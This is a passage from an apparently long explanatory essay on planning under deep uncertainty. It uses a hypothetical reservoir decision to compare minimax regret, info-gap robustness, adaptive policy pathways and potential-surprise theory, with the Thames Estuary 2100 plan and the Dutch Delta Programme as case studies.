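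With two uncertainties, the council could just look at the table. PRIM is more useful when there are thirty, because it tends not to cut along uncertainties that make no difference, so the description usually leaves them out. But the sides of its boxes are parallel to the axes, so it describes diagonal boundaries poorly. In the example, neither box includes the failure at a 50 per cent loss and 10 per cent growth. Parker and colleagues tested the results of scenario discovery on users in two experiments and found that users preferred more accurate descriptions.

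### Deciding whether the failures matter

The council must then decide whether this weakness is a reason to choose a different plan. Suppose that, on average, Large costs 25 million more than Expandable in futures outside the box and 50 million less in futures inside it. Large then has the lower expected cost only if the chance of a future inside the box is above one in three.

A Bayesian would make the same kind of break-even calculation, but the analysts bring in probabilities at the end, for one combination of conditions they already know to be important. Critics reply that the analysts already introduced probabilities when they chose the futures.

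Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, used this approach at the Port of Los Angeles, which had to decide whether to strengthen a terminal against extreme floods at the terminal's next upgrade. The edges of the port's twenty container terminals lie about 3.7 metres above mean sea level, and high-voltage cables run beneath the terminals at about 2.8 metres.

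To plan for the worst case, the port would have needed to know what it was. The highest published projections of sea-level rise by 2100 have differed greatly between assessments. For high emissions, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a range of 0.52 to 0.98 metres, with about a one in three chance that the true figure would fall outside it. New findings about how ice sheets move can change the projections radically.

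Sriver and colleagues gave probability distributions only to well-understood factors. They varied the others across many runs and looked for the conditions in which strengthening the terminal would be worth its cost. This showed how probable those conditions had to be to justify the investment, and they compared that threshold with the less reliable estimates available. They point out that analysts who treat a well-understood factor as deeply uncertain waste computing time, but the reverse mistake may lead them to recommend a plan that fails in futures nobody explored. A full probabilistic analysis led to similar investment advice.

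### Revising the plan

Analysts use a plan's failures to design a better one. Because Expandable fails only when the river declines and demand grows, the city could add a programme to repair leaking pipes. The engineers would then test the new plan against all the same futures to find where it fails.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this cycle on global sustainable development. No fixed policy was robust, so they tried policies with milestones and settled on one they called Safety Valve. They used a computer to search for its worst future, and compared its expected regret with that of its best alternative in the futures where it did worst. Finally, they tested it against a range of surprising futures. Most robust plans from such studies adapt over time.

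In a later version of the procedure, *many-objective Robust Decision Making*, a computer generates the plans instead of people. The analysts state several objectives, such as low cost, reliable supply and healthy fish stocks, and the computer repeatedly varies and combines plans to find those that no other plan beats on every objective. The analysts then test these plans across many futures, as in the basic version. The council does not have to decide in advance how much money the fish are worth, and the computer may find a plan that nobody would have proposed. The later tests remain essential because a plan that does well on every objective in the expected future can still fail badly in others.

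### Rules for comparing plans

To decide which plan is the most robust, the city needs a measure of robustness, and the common measures give different results even for the reservoir table.

The *worst-cost* rule, which is Wald's, looks at each plan's highest cost. *Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951 and Rennels and colleagues used to compare paths of emission cuts, picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. For the reservoirs,

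regret of plan j in state s = cost of j in s − the lowest cost of any plan in s.

In millions, the regrets in the three states are 0, 0 and 60 for Keep, 40, 10 and 0 for Large, and 10, 5 and 20 for Expandable. A third rule is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting a good enough result. Under this rule, the city sets a cost limit and counts the states in which each plan stays within it.

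| Plan | Worst cost | Largest regret | States passed with a limit of 60 | States passed with a limit of 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | 120 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 60 | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Expandable | 80 | 20 | 2 | 2 |

The city builds Large under the worst-cost rule and Expandable under minimax regret. Under satisficing with a limit of 60 million, Large is the only plan that stays within the limit in every future. If the limit is 45 million, Large exceeds it in every future, and Keep and Expandable tie, even though Keep overshoots by 75 million in Shifted and Expandable by only 35 million.

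The worst-cost rule can lead to strange decisions when every plan does badly in the same state. Suppose the city adds a column for an earthquake that would cost 200 million with Keep, 201 million with Expandable and 202 million with Large. Keep now has the lowest worst cost, so the city chooses it. This saves 1 or 2 million in an earthquake but risks paying 60 million more than necessary if the river shifts. Under minimax regret the city still picks Expandable, because its regret in the earthquake is only 1 million.

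Lempert and colleagues prefer regret for a similar reason, and call a plan robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and by several standards of value. If "small" means no more than 20 million, Expandable meets the limit in all three states, and each of the other plans meets it in two. Unlike with minimax regret, a single extreme future doesn't determine the choice of plan. Lempert and colleagues also describe a relative version, which divides the regret by the best achievable result, because missing out on $100 matters more to someone who could have earned $200 than to someone who could have earned $1 million. If the city divides each regret by the lowest cost in the same state, Keep and Expandable tie, each with a largest regret of 100 per cent.

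Savage offered minimax regret as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about their probabilities, and only where some plan's largest loss would seem acceptably small to everyone. According to Lempert and colleagues, he found that it can be too sensitive to improbable disasters, that it ignores how many people hold each view, and that members of a group can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give to different futures. None of these rules suits everyone. For example, an entrepreneur willing to risk everything for a fortune cares most about the few futures in which a fortune is possible.

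### How an unchosen plan can change the choice

Adding another option to the table shows a second defect of minimax regret. Suppose a company offers to build the city a desalination plant that would cost 60 million if the river stays the same or gets drier, but only 20 million if the river shifts, because neighbouring towns would then buy the plant's surplus water.

The lowest possible cost in Shifted falls from 60 million to 20 million, so the regret of each of the three reservoirs in that state rises by 40 million. The largest regret is now 100 million for Keep, 60 million for Expandable and 40 million for Large. The plant's largest regret is 50 million, because the city could have spent only 10 million if the river had stayed the same. Large now has the smallest maximum regret, so the city switches to it from Expandable, even though it doesn't choose the plant and has learned nothing new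 about the river or the reservoirs.

This violates a principle economists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show how widespread the problem is when planners use the rule for infrastructure. They prove that if a plan is the cheapest in at least one scenario, adding a suitable extra option can make it the minimax-regret choice. For example, adding a scheme that earned the city 50 million if the river stayed the same and cost 120 million otherwise would make Keep the winner. A lobbyist could get the city to choose either Keep or Large by picking which unwanted option to add.

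This matters because planners use the rule to choose between projects. Anderson and Zachary cite the operator of Britain's electricity grid, which uses it each year to decide which reinforcements to start. If private firms propose the projects, a firm may gain from submitting one that it doesn't expect to win. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, adding a project that the planner would never choose prevents another project from being approved.

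Regret has a partial defence. Lempert and colleagues describe it as a comparison that people in the future will make with what a planner with perfect foresight would have chosen. If the city really could have had the plant, those people might well blame the city for spending 40 million more than necessary. But this gives the city no reason to respond to an offer that someone made only to influence the result.

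The defect is also hard to repair. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any rule that combines regrets in a continuous way and satisfies the principle is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A planner who uses regrets without probabilities therefore has to accept that unchosen options can affect the choice. They suggest measuring regret from the median option instead of the best, which makes the rule harder to manipulate because one extreme offer has less effect on the median.

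Minimax regret and the worst-cost rule can also give different answers depending on how planners group decisions. Anderson and Zachary imagine two identical projects, each of which costs 3 in one scenario and saves 4 in the other. A planner who considers each project separately would do both, because losing 3 is better than missing a saving of 4. If the planner considers them together, doing just one is better because it limits the largest possible loss or missed saving to 4. That may be sensible hedging, but two departments deciding separately would build twice as much as one deciding for both.

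### Two scenarios out of nineteen

Anderson and Zachary also found that at most n + 1 scenarios determine a minimax decision if the plan consists of n quantities that the planner can adjust freely and the costs meet a mild mathematical condition. For a single quantity, such as the size of a reservoir, two scenarios are enough.

In 2015 Britain's electricity system operator had to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. New capacity cost £49,000 per megawatt, and the operator valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000. It applied minimax regret to five main scenarios and fourteen variations, such as a severe winter or low output from renewables, and recommended 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme variations alone determined this figure. The operator could have changed any of the other seventeen scenarios, including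 all five main ones, without affecting the recommendation, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

The operator had avoided giving probabilities to nineteen scenarios, but its decision depended on how extreme it had made two of them, and that choice may be just as hard to defend as a set of probabilities. In 2021 a government panel of experts was still concerned that the two scenarios might be too extreme. Choices from a list of projects can be even more sensitive to the scenarios used. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios in which removing any one scenario changes the decision.

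As a remedy, they propose bringing back a little information about likelihoods. A planner might specify only that each extreme scenario is less likely than the main scenario it varies, and then guard against the worst set of probabilities that fits this condition. Many more scenarios then influence the plan. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, and it requires far less information than a full set of probabilities.

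The electricity case also shows a danger in the advice to include doubtful futures, because under a minimax rule an impossible future can determine the whole decision. Lempert and colleagues recommend that analysts examine any pivotal future and remove it if it is implausible. That is sensible, but someone then has to judge the plausibility of the futures about which the least is known.

### Info-gap theory

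A planner may have one best estimate and no idea how wrong it could be. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed *info-gap theory* for this situation. The planner first sets a requirement, such as a limit on cost, and then works out how far the estimate could be from the truth before a plan might miss it. For plan q and cost limit c, the *robustness function* is

ĥ(q, c) = the largest h for which the cost of q is at most c for every u in U(h).

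Here u is the uncertain quantity and U(h) is the set of all values within a distance h of the estimate. The planner prefers the plan with the largest ĥ. In robust optimisation, the planner chooses the size of the uncertainty set in advance, but here the size is the result of the calculation.

Suppose the city's best estimate is that the river will lose 10 per cent of its flow. Same, Drier and Shifted correspond to losses of 0, 20 and 60 per cent, and costs change linearly between them. With a limit of 60 million, Keep is acceptable up to a loss of 30 per cent, so its robustness is 20 percentage points. The table gives the results for three limits.

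| Cost limit (millions) | Keep | Expandable | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 12.5 points | 10 points | Misses the limit |
| 50 | 15 points | 15.7 points | 10 points |
| 60 | 20 points | 27.1 points | 50 points |

Each spending limit favours a different plan. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, regards such reversals as a general feature of decisions under uncertainty, because the right choice depends on what the decision maker needs. A council that can spend at most 45 million has good reason to prefer a different reservoir from a council that can spend 60 million. But a council with no firm limit could choose one that favours whichever plan it wants.

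Info-gap theory also covers good surprises. *Opportuneness* measures the smallest error in the estimate that would make an exceptionally good result possible. For example, the city could limit its spending to 10 million only if it had chosen Keep and the river lost 10 points less than expected.

### The dispute about local robustness

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory for years. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* presents theorems showing that the theory's robustness model is a simple case of Wald's worst-case model and is equivalent to an older measure, the *radius of stability*, which is how far a system can move from a given point before it first becomes unacceptable. Sniedovich (2012) calls it incautious to use such a measure for severe uncertainty. If the range of possibilities is vast and the estimate is poor, a search that starts from the estimate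 and stops at the first failure may miss most of what could happen.

Suppose one plan meets the city's requirement for any loss of flow up to 25 per cent and fails for all larger losses. A second plan fails only for losses between 12 and 13 per cent, because of a quirk in its pumps. If the city estimates a loss of 10 per cent, the first plan has a robustness of 15 percentage points and the second has 2. The city would therefore choose the first, even though the second meets the requirement for almost every loss, including after a shift.

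Ben-Haim replies that worst-case analysis and info-gap theory answer different questions. A planner can find the worst case only if there is a meaningful limit to how bad things can get. Without one, the planner can still sensibly work out how wrong the models can be before the result becomes unacceptable. If they can be very wrong, the planner can be confident over a wide range, so Ben-Haim rejects the description of the theory as local. In his view, whether a given robustness is large enough is a matter for the analyst's judgment.

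Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, since the robustness function requires a plan to work even at the worst value in U(h), but how much this matters in practice depends on the problem. In the reservoir example, costs never fall as the river loses more water, so a plan that fails at one loss also fails at every larger one. The plan that can withstand the largest error in the estimate therefore also works over the widest range of losses, and moving the estimate from 10 to 15 per cent wouldn't change the order of the plans that meet the limit. When a plan fails at scattered values, or when several uncertain quantities interact, the order can depend heavily on the estimate.

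Ben-Haim's reply is also weakest after a regime shift, when the city needs it most. To judge whether 27 points of robustness is enough, the engineers need some idea of how far the river might depart from their estimate, and they can't learn that from the old record. He also argues that the more robust plan is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. He cites evidence from foraging animals and from financial markets, where competition eliminates those who bet badly. He accepts that this doesn't always hold. Unlike the city, which builds its reservoir once, animals and traders make the same kind of bet many times.

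## The case for plans designed to be changed

The city builds its reservoir once, but it doesn't have to decide everything when construction starts. If nobody can say whether the river will shift, the city can pay for the ability to respond and decide the rest when it knows more. Expandable is one such plan. It works only if the city notices a shift and acts in time, which the reservoir table assumes.

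### From experiments to pathways

The ecologist C. S. Holling set out an influential early version of this idea in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). Ecosystems will keep surprising their managers, so Holling wanted managers to treat each policy as an experiment whose results could change the next one. This *adaptive management* suits problems where a failed experiment is small and reversible, such as setting fishing quotas, which a manager can vary from year to year. It doesn't suit the choice of a reservoir, because the city can't build three on one river and compare them.

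Assumption-Based Planning, which James Dewar and colleagues developed at RAND, starts from an existing plan. The planners look for assumptions that could prove false and would make the plan fail if they did. For each one they choose *signposts*, which are quantities that would show the assumption failing. They also choose actions to keep the assumption true and actions to prepare for its failure. Keep depends on the assumption that a given amount of rain will continue to produce about the same flow. That assumption failed in Perth, where flow per millimetre of rain would have been a better signpost than rainfall alone.

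Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave brought the approach into public policy in 2001, under the name *adaptive policymaking*. They paired signposts with *triggers*, the signpost values at which a planned response begins. Politicians agree on the response in advance, so nobody has to reopen the whole debate when a signpost reaches its trigger.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines adaptive policymaking with maps that show how one measure can follow another. Its method is now the standard way to design a plan that is meant to be changed.

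### Drawing the map

The planners first work out the conditions under which each measure stops meeting its objective, which Haasnoot and colleagues call its *adaptation tipping point*. A measure can reach this point without a regime shift, since a river that declines smoothly will also eventually push a reservoir past its limit. Suppose the city's present reservoir copes until the river has lost 10 per cent of its flow, the small new one until it has lost 25 per cent, and the enlarged one, or Large, until it has lost 60 per cent. The planners can work out these limits from engineering and the city's chosen standard of service, without predicting when or whether the river will reach them.

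Next, the planners map the routes from one measure to another. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, describe a diagram like a metro map, with time or changing conditions along one axis. Each line represents a measure and ends at that measure's tipping point. Stations mark where planners can switch to another measure. The city could keep its present reservoir and later build Large, or build the small one now and enlarge it later.

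The map helps the planners choose first steps that keep good routes open. If the city gives the small dam ordinary foundations, the dam's line on the map ends at 25 per cent with no station on it. With stronger foundations, the city can raise the dam later. It may also need to buy the land that a bigger lake would flood.

Finally, the planners set signposts and triggers. A trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because building takes time:

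trigger = tipping point − (years needed to respond × expected change per year)

If enlarging the dam takes ten years and the river loses one percentage point of flow a year, the city must start when the loss reaches 15 per cent. At two points a year, it must start at 5 per cent. At three, it should have started before the decline began. Planners can therefore draw the map without a forecast, but to set the triggers they must forecast how fast the river will change. That speed is hardest to forecast for a sudden shift, which also leaves the least time to respond.

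### What an open option is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 why keeping a choice open can be worth money even to a planner who doesn't mind risk. A planner who compares an irreversible project only with never doing it will go ahead too often if waiting would bring useful information.

Suppose Keep and Large are the city's only plans and the chance of a shift is 40 per cent, with the rest split between Same and Drier 14 to 5 as before. Keep has an expected cost of 58.7 million and Large 54 million, so a city that must choose now builds Large. But suppose it can wait, and build Large only if the river shifts. Construction would then come late, and shortages in the meantime would bring the total in that state to 90 million. The expected cost of waiting is

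0.6 × 17.9 + 0.4 × 90 = 46.7 million,

where 17.9 million is the average cost of Keep if there is no shift. Waiting saves 7.3 million because the city usually finds that it never needed the big dam.

Waiting can also close options. If developers fill the valley with houses, the city can no longer build there at any reasonable price. By this argument, the better step is the one that is easier to undo, which may mean buying land early, since the city can sell it again.

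*Engineering options analysis* estimates the monetary value of this kind of flexibility. Analysts simulate many possible futures in which managers follow a rule, such as enlarging the dam after two dry years in a row. They then run the same futures without the option, and the difference in average cost is the option's value. Suppose the stronger foundations cost 2 million, and being able to enlarge the dam saves 35 million if the river shifts. The foundations are worth buying if the chance of a shift is above about 6 per cent.

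Calculating an option's average payoff requires probabilities. Traders in financial options can partly avoid this, because they can reproduce an option's payoff by buying and selling the underlying share. The share's price therefore largely determines the option's price, whatever anyone believes about the chance of a rise. Planners can't do the same with a river's flow, because nobody trades it. An analyst without probabilities can still report the break-even chance, which is the probability at which the option's expected benefit equals its cost. When the option is cheap, that probability may be low enough for everyone to agree to pay for it.

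### When the signal comes late

In the reservoir table, Expandable costs 80 million if the river shifts. Suppose that figure holds only if the city starts the enlargement in time, and that the cost is 130 million if the signal comes late. That is more than Keep's 120 million, because the city has paid for a small reservoir and a rushed enlargement and still suffers shortages. Large is still the cheapest plan if the river shifts, at 60 million, so Expandable's regret is 20 million with a timely signal and 70 million with a late one.

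Let q be the chance that the signal arrives in time. Expandable's expected regret in Shifted is below 40 million, Large's largest regret, only if

20q + 70(1 − q) < 40,

which means that q must be above 60 per cent. This calculation has no probability for the shift itself, but it needs one for the signal. A planner who refuses to give that one either has to count "shifted, with a late signal" as a separate state. Expandable's largest regret is then 70 million, the highest of the three plans, and minimax regret switches from Expandable to Large.

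A Bayesian city faces the same problem. Expandable has the lowest expected cost when the chance of a shift is between 18 and 54 per cent, but that range narrows to between 30 and 37 per cent if the signal arrives in time in only 60 per cent of cases. If the signal is less than about 52 per cent reliable, Expandable does not have the lowest expected cost at any chance of a shift.

To see whether 60 per cent is a demanding standard, suppose, as in the earlier example, that each year independently has a one-in-twenty chance of water restrictions before a shift and a one-in-two chance after it. The city could start enlarging after one year of restrictions, or wait for two or three in a row.

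| Trigger | Average wait for a false alarm under the old regime | Average wait after a shift | Chance of a signal within five years of a shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year of restrictions | 20 years | 2 years | 97% |
| Two in a row | 420 years | 6 years | 59% |
| Three in a row | 8,420 years | 14 years | 25% |

If the city has five years to react, a trigger of two dry years in a row just misses the 60 per cent mark. A trigger of one dry year easily meets it, but has a 79 per cent chance of setting off an enlargement over thirty years even if the old regime continues. A city that uses the one-year trigger will therefore probably end up building a big reservoir in two stages anyway.

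The city can do better with a signpost that changes earlier, such as soil moisture, and some researchers look for statistical warning signs of a shift. But the table also assumes that the engineers know how often a shifted river would cause restrictions. If it would cause them in one year in four, the average wait for two such years in a row rises from 6 years to 20.

### London's tidal defences

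The best-known plan of this type is Thames Estuary 2100, which protects London from the sea. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, and its partners published the first version in 2012. About 1.42 million people live behind 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that close across the river when the agency expects a dangerously high tide. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the thresholds that determine when each part of these defences needs work.

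| Threshold | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise the walls upstream by 0.5 metres, and later by another 0.5 |
| The 1-in-1,000 water level at Southend, on the coast, passes 5.24 metres | Raise the defences downstream by 0.3 to 0.6 metres |
| The 1-in-1,000 water level at the barrier passes 6.5 metres | Upgrade or replace the barrier, and raise the downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 metres |

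The water has a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the 1-in-1,000 level in any year. The limit is 50 closures because engineers need time between them for maintenance. In every case the agency must finish the work before the estuary reaches the threshold, so it has to start years or decades earlier.

These thresholds and the dates both depend on probabilities. The agency has to estimate a 1-in-1,000 water level with a statistical model because it can't be read off a gauge. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a program that repeatedly simulates tides, storm surges, river flow and the accuracy of flood forecasts to project how often the barrier will close. Partly because of its results, the agency brought forward the first deadline for raising London's upstream walls from 2065 to 2050.

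The agency checks a set of indicators every five years and revises the plan every ten. *Thames Estuary 2100* (Environment Agency, 2021), the first ten-year monitoring review, found that the sea at Southend rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. River flows also seemed to be increasing, but like the reservoir city, the agency couldn't tell whether the change was lasting or due to chance, even though the Thames is one of the most closely monitored rivers in the world.

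The full revision followed in 2023. Besides the new date for the upstream walls, the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives 2040 instead of 2050 as the deadline for deciding the barrier's future. The agency also found that planning the downstream work takes 10 to 15 years, not the 5 it had allowed. A trigger based on the old figure would have started that planning up to ten years late.

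The agency has so far changed the plan's dates but not its routes. In 2012 it favoured two options, improving the present barrier or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. By 2023 the options' costs and benefits had become more similar, so it kept every option open. There are now seven, and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes four of them as very similar in value. This weakens the case for keeping them all open. If four routes are about equally good, the agency loses little by picking the wrong one, while starting late could cost far more. Further study is worth paying for only if it might show that some of the four are better than others.

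Keeping the options open also has a drawback, because the agency needs rights to land for every option until it chooses, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. It is looking for barrier sites within two areas of 4 and 7 square kilometres. Some of the options would allow later additions, though. The agency expects London to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120 whichever option it chooses, and it could add these to a new barrier at either site.

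In August 2026 the timetable came into doubt. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, not in 2070, because it closes more often than they had expected. A new one could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. If it took 30 years, the decision would be needed between 2020 and 2030, at least ten years before the 2040 deadline. According to the same report, closures will reach 50 a year by 2035. If that is an average, the barrier will reach its limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

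Monitoring revealed the problem, which might have gone unnoticed for longer under a plan fixed in 2012. But the Thames is a favourable case, because the sea rises gradually and in one direction. If the agency can lose ten years or more on a slow trend with decades of data, a city facing a sudden shift in its river should not expect a signal in time.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands runs a similar programme for the whole country, covering flood defences, fresh water and damage from extreme weather. Its planners express many of their tipping points in metres of sea-level rise. At IJmuiden, where sluices let inland water drain into the North Sea, pumps will have to start taking over at a rise of about 0.4 metres. At the Afsluitdijk, the long dam across the former Zuiderzee, the figure is 0.8 to 1 metre.

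According to the Delta Programme's *The approach*, the planners ask every six years whether they need to change course. The first evaluation led to updated national decisions and regional strategies in the 2021 programme. The second began in mid-2023, and Co Verdaas, the government's delta commissioner, presented it on 7 September 2026. DutchNews (2026) reported that Verdaas wants spending to rise from about 1 per cent of national income, just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2 per cent, though even that would not prevent all the damage from climate change. The infrastructure ministry said that carrying on as before "is not an option". IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns* adds that dams, dikes and barriers are reaching their physical limits.

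This goes further than any recommendation in the London reviews because it questions the measures as well as their timing. But it is only advice, and the government has to find the money. In the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, one member had already warned that the fund for this work was too small for the existing programme.

### Knowing and not acting

Signposts and triggers help people who would act if they knew more. But Verdaas suggested, in recommendations accompanying the 2026 Delta Programme, that the Netherlands already knew which decisions it needed to make, and that the main question was how to organise and pay for the work.

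London's barrier has a similar history. The North Sea flood of 1953 was a clear signal, but the barrier didn't open until 31 years later. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke notes this delay in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* and wants a decision well before 2040, partly because of "potential political wobbles". She also points to the winter of 2013–14, when high tides and heavy rain forced 50 closures that nobody had planned for. A single bad winter doesn't breach a limit defined as an average, so officials could treat it either as a warning or as bad luck. Using an average prevents false alarms, but it also gives a reluctant government a defensible reason to wait.

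Responsibility is also divided. The Environment Agency owns only 12 per cent of the defences in the estuary, so landowners and councils have to meet most of the deadlines. Money is short as well. IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* put the cost of the whole plan at £16 billion, less than the latest figure for a new barrier alone, though the two estimates may not cover the same things.

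Flexible plans depend more on later decision-makers than fixed ones do. If the city builds Large, the present council pays and the job is done. If it builds Expandable, it relies on a later council to spend a lot of money on the evidence of a few dry years, perhaps just before an election. The present council can make that easier by setting aside the money, buying the land, and recording the trigger and who must act on it, but these steps don't fully bind later councils.

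The city should therefore include political delay when it estimates how often the signal will come too late. If the warning comes in time in 80 per cent of cases, and the council in office acts promptly in 70 per cent of those, the enlargement starts in time in only 56 per cent of cases. That is below the 60 per cent needed to justify Expandable, so on the regret comparison the city should build Large now.

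## The case that no list of future states is complete

Signposts and triggers only work for changes that someone thought to monitor. The invented city could measure its river's flow for decades and still have no response ready for a spill from the mine upstream, because its reservoir table has no column for a spill. Even perfect probabilities for the three listed states, Same, Drier and Shifted, would not help the city with this fourth one. Some economists and philosophers consider such unlisted states the deepest problem in planning.

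### Small worlds

Savage's theorem derives probabilities from consistent preferences, but he did not think it applied everywhere. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), a Probability Management article by his son, quotes the two proverbs Savage used to explain the theory. The theory follows "Look before you leap" and opposes "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a *small world*, where people can consider every possibility before they act.

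Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describes how much work that inspection takes. The planner imagines every piece of evidence that could ever arrive and asks what they would believe after seeing it. The answers will probably contradict each other, so the planner adjusts them until they are consistent. A single starting distribution then summarises all these beliefs, and updating it by Bayes' rule is a mechanical calculation. A planner who has finished this work can't be surprised, because they have already considered everything they could learn.

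The city's engineers could do this for wet and dry years, but not for a mine they have never thought about. Trying harder would help only up to a point. Binmore remarks that nobody would argue that Newton should have explored whether speeds near the speed of light add up in the usual way. He still regards Savage's theory as a good modelling tool, and objects only to the claim that it is the only rational way to make every decision.

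The economists John Kay and Mervyn King brought this argument to a wide public in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They distinguish puzzles, which are fully specified and have one right answer, from mysteries, which are not fully specified and have no single right answer. They argue that economists and banks replace mysteries with puzzles they can solve, and then forget they have done so. Goldman Sachs and other banks calculated the risks in their portfolios before the 2008 financial crisis. Such calculations can be free of errors and still mislead, because a probability calculated from a model leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

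The argument is hardest to answer for true novelties. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have given a probability that someone would invent it, because describing it well enough to bet on would have meant inventing it. Kay and King advise decision makers to first ask what is going on, settle on the best account they can give, and choose plans that would survive if that account proved wrong.

### A column for everything else

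The obvious way to complete a list of future states is to add a column called "anything else". Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, finds this proposal in a 1981 paper in *Risk Analysis* by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. They imagined a critic who would never trust a risk analysis because of the scenarios the analyst hadn't thought of. They answered by putting all of those scenarios in a catch-all category.

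The economist G. L. S. Shackle had already considered this idea, under the name *residual hypothesis*, and called the belief that it could rescue probability an "insidious fallacy". One of his complaints was that if the city discovers the mine, and the catch-all is too small to cover it, the chances of Same, Drier and Shifted must fall, although nothing about the river has changed. Bayesians can fairly answer that the three old columns tacitly assumed the water would be drinkable, and that this assumption has become less certain.

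Shackle's other complaint is harder to answer. The city has no way to know how large the catch-all should be, and people tend to make it too small. Derbyshire gives the example of people estimating their chance of being late tomorrow. Their estimate is usually lower than the total they would get by separately estimating the chances of oversleeping, getting stuck in traffic and running into a friend.

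Even with a probability, the new column would need costs. Suppose the city starts with 70 per cent for Same, 25 for Drier and 5 for Shifted, which makes Keep 6.25 million cheaper than Expandable on average. It then gives "anything else" 5 per cent and shrinks the others in proportion. Expandable becomes the better plan only if Keep would cost at least about 119 million more than Expandable in the unlisted future. If "anything else" gets 10 per cent, the figure is about 56 million. The city needs to know this difference in cost, which depends entirely on what happens. For example, a bigger dam would not help if the river were poisoned, and it would be a liability in an earthquake.

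Karni and Vierø (2016) found a way to assign a utility to consequences that nobody can describe, by inferring it from a person's choices. This makes the mathematics work, but this utility measures how much the person fears or welcomes the unknown, not what the unknown will do to a reservoir.

Philosophers also disagree about whether "everything else" means anything definite, since knowing which possibilities are left over seems to require a grasp of all of them. But if it is left out, the listed states have a total probability of 100 per cent, and a city that believed this should be willing to bet everything it owns that one of them will happen.

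### Measuring surprise

Shackle's alternative was to measure disbelief. The city's engineers rate how surprised they would be by each outcome, from 0 if it seems perfectly possible to, say, 10 if it seems impossible. They might give Same and Drier 0 and Shifted 4. These ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so when the engineers learn about the mine, they can give a spill 6 without changing the other ratings. For each plan, they then pick the gain and the loss that most hold their attention, based on size and surprise, and compare the plans on those.

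This makes it easy to add a state once someone has thought of it. Until then, it handles that state no better than a probability would. The engineers would not be at all surprised if *something* unlisted happened, but they can't attach a gain or a loss to it, so it can't influence their choice. The method also disregards all but two outcomes of each plan, and different people will find different outcomes striking.

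Derbyshire uses Britain's response to COVID-19 as evidence against relying on probabilities. In early 2020 the government modelled the epidemic first and delayed a strict quarantine by two weeks. One estimate is that acting a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. But the models already included how fast the virus spread and underestimated it, so a longer list of future states would not have fixed the error.

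A better argument for Shackle's approach is its effect on people's imagination. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, recounts how planners at Shell wrote scenarios before the oil crises of the 1970s and deliberately gave them no probabilities. When they did attach probabilities, people stopped examining the unlikely futures in detail. One scenario described an oil crisis, and Shell cut its production capacity in time. This is a single success, known largely through a former chief economist of the company, and nobody has counted the firms whose scenarios were wrong.

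Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, reports a controlled experiment in which people gave values for extreme outcomes under three wordings, including "probable" and "plausible". The paper concludes that an adapted scenario-planning exercise helps people expect surprises. Wider ranges for known quantities are useful, but the city could double its range for the river's flow and still fail to consider the mine.

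### Making room for a discovery

Suppose the city does find out about the mine. Bayes' rule can't tell it what to believe next, because the rule only moves probability between states that are already on the list. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this situation. The new state takes some probability, and the old states share what is left in the same proportions as before. If the new state gets δ (delta), each old state s goes from P(s) to

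P⁺(s) = (1 − δ) × P(s).

Discovering a new possibility adds states and scales down the probabilities of the original ones, whereas ordinary learning removes states and scales up the rest. As Karni and Vierø describe it, the person's attitude to risk and the relative likelihoods of the original events stay the same after the discovery.

If the city gives the spill 10 per cent, each of the other three states keeps nine-tenths of its old probability, as the second column of figures in this table shows. Same was 14 times as likely as Shifted before the discovery, and it still is. The rule doesn't determine the 10 per cent, so the city has to get it from somewhere else.

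| State | Before | After discovering the mine | After discovering a second cause of a shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 70% | 63% | 63% |
| Drier | 25% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Shifted | 5% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Mine spill | Not listed | 10% | Not listed |

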